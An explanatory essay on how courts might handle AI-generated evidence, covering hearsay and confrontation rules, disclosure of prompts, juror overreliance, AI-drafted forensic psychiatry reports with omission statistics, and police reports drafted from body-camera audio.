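*Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* (Harris, 2026) describes how lawyers used Claude to assess a wrongful death case. They gave it three security-camera videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. Claude produced a frame-by-frame breakdown, calculated the car's speed, and estimated stopping distances and reaction times under several assumptions. It also explained its analysis when the lawyers asked.

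A cross-examiner could ask a human accident investigator why they chose one reaction time over another, and the investigator would have to defend the choice. If the lawyers asked Claude the same question, it would generate another explanation, which may or may not describe how it produced the earlier estimate. The lawyer who typed the prompt can describe only the prompt and the response.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin suggests treating AI output as hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, though the officer generally couldn't repeat the same conclusion from another person. Bellin would extend that restriction to AI and use the existing hearsay framework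 to decide which AI statements courts should admit.

Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the rule could still be changed, since hearsay law already deals with people who can't be cross-examined because they are dead or missing. Bellin's proposal has a different problem, which is that several hearsay exceptions depend on human motives. For example, courts admit what patients tell their doctors partly because patients want the right treatment. An LLM has no obvious equivalent motive, so courts would need some other reason to trust its statements and might end up asking for the validation studies that Rule 707 would require.

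Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court limited how far a forensic expert can pass on the statements of an absent laboratory analyst. If an LLM formed the reasons, there is no analyst to call. Harris considers it an open question whether anyone can confront a machine's opinion at all, and whether testimony from a person who sponsors it would solve the problem.

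The opposing side can test the software instead of cross-examining it. It can change one fact and run the system again, repeat the same prompt to see whether the answer varies, or check each claim against the file. These tests may expose errors that a confident human witness could explain away, but they require access to the system. Under the note to the revised Rule 707, courts would therefore consider what records a system keeps, whether the parties can reproduce its output and whether the opponent has access.

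Access to prompts matters too, because asking an AI system for the strongest case against a defendant will produce different reasons from asking for a balanced assessment. Baker Botts reports that only a handful of US courts have addressed whether an expert's prompts can enter the record. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes an Ontario proposal, awaiting government approval, that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing law could already cover AI-generated evidence.

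Jurors may give generated reasons too much weight even when a judge has properly admitted those reasons as evidence. Jawwaad Johnson of the National Center for State Courts observes that people often treat AI output as factual (Runyon, 2025, *AI evidence in jury trials*). The draft note suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. It is uncertain whether that would work, since warnings did little to help the LLM judges that Cai and colleagues tested.

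When a human expert signs a report that an LLM drafted, Rule 702 applies and the opposing lawyer can question the expert. The lawyer might ask why the report uses "indicates" when the laboratory's scale uses "supports". An expert who had weighed the evidence could answer, but one who approved the sentence because it read well would have to make up a reason on the witness stand.

### Whether AI should write a psychiatric opinion

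Forensic psychiatrists face this problem when they report on matters such as a defendant's fitness to stand trial. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, argues for "AI around the report" instead of AI writing it. An LLM could index records, transcribe interviews, build a chronology and summarise documents. The psychiatrist would judge credibility, weigh conflicting evidence and form the opinion. This is one psychiatrist's position, but it agrees with guidance from the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses. The Academy classes AI-generated opinion as an extreme risk and treats having AI write the entire report as a clear violation of an expert's duties.

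Hudon's main argument is that a court needs to follow the path from the facts to the opinion, and the expert has to be able to defend each step. An LLM can produce a coherent path while leaving out a fact that points the other way, such as a witness who contradicts the defendant. Hudon summarises several studies of medical text that show how common omissions are:

| LLM and text | Invented content | Omissions |
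|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, clinical summaries | In 42% of summaries | In 47% of summaries |
| GPT-4 Turbo, discharge narratives | 0.23 per narrative (physicians: 0.31) | 1.75 per narrative (physicians: 0.86) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, clinical summaries | In 2 of 100 summaries | In 25 of 100 summaries |

The studies used different texts and methods, so the rows don't form a trend. The two GPT-4 models are also old. Omissions were still common in the newest study, although invented content was rare.

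These figures also raise a problem for Hudon's proposal. Hudon considers summaries suitable for AI because a person can verify them against the records. A false statement is easy to check if it links to its source, but to find an omission, the psychiatrist has to read the records, which takes up much of the time the summary saved. A psychiatrist who relies on a summary that omits a contradictory witness may get the case wrong even if they write every word of the opinion themselves.

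Hudon would also allow an LLM to polish the language once the expert has formed an opinion, but warns that even harmless-looking changes can alter how certain or dangerous something sounds. The warning seems right, but it is in tension with allowing the polishing, which is safe only if the expert compares the old and new wording of every conclusion.

There is a reasonable case for using LLMs more widely. Human experts disagree when they review the same information, and Hudon cites a review of 24 studies that identified ten cognitive biases in forensic psychiatry and found structured methods more promising against bias than self-awareness. An LLM could apply such a method by checking every report against the same list of questions, or by arguing for the opinion that the expert rejected. In the discharge study, GPT-4 Turbo invented less information than the physicians did. And if Hatherley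 and colleagues are right about experts' stated reasons, an expert's signature doesn't guarantee that the explanation reflects how the expert reached the conclusion.

These points support using an LLM to criticise a finished opinion more than using one to write the first draft. Forming an opinion first is a form of cognitive forcing, though a persuasive but wrong criticism could still do harm. Direct evidence is scarce either way. Hudon acknowledges that some of the recommendations are inferences from other fields rather than results of trials in forensic psychiatry. A useful trial would give psychiatrists mock files with conflicting evidence and vary whether they saw generated text before or after forming an opinion.

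If an expert uses an LLM, Hudon recommends recording the model, its version, the task, the sources and what the expert accepted or rejected. The Federal Court of Canada's guidance also states that expert reports should disclose AI use in the summary of their methods. Such records would give a cross-examiner specific details to ask about.

### Police reports drafted from recordings

Some US police departments use software such as Axon's Draft One to draft officers' reports from body-worn camera audio. These drafts summarise a recording rather than explain a score, so anyone with the recording can check much of the text. But an officer may testify from the report months later, when they may remember the draft's wording more clearly than the event. If the draft says that a man "lunged", a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer saw a lunge or just accepted the software's wording.

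A California law in force since January 2026 requires police reports written with AI to disclose its use. The officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true, and the department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The signature makes the officer answerable for a word such as "lunged", and the saved draft shows whether the word came from the software.
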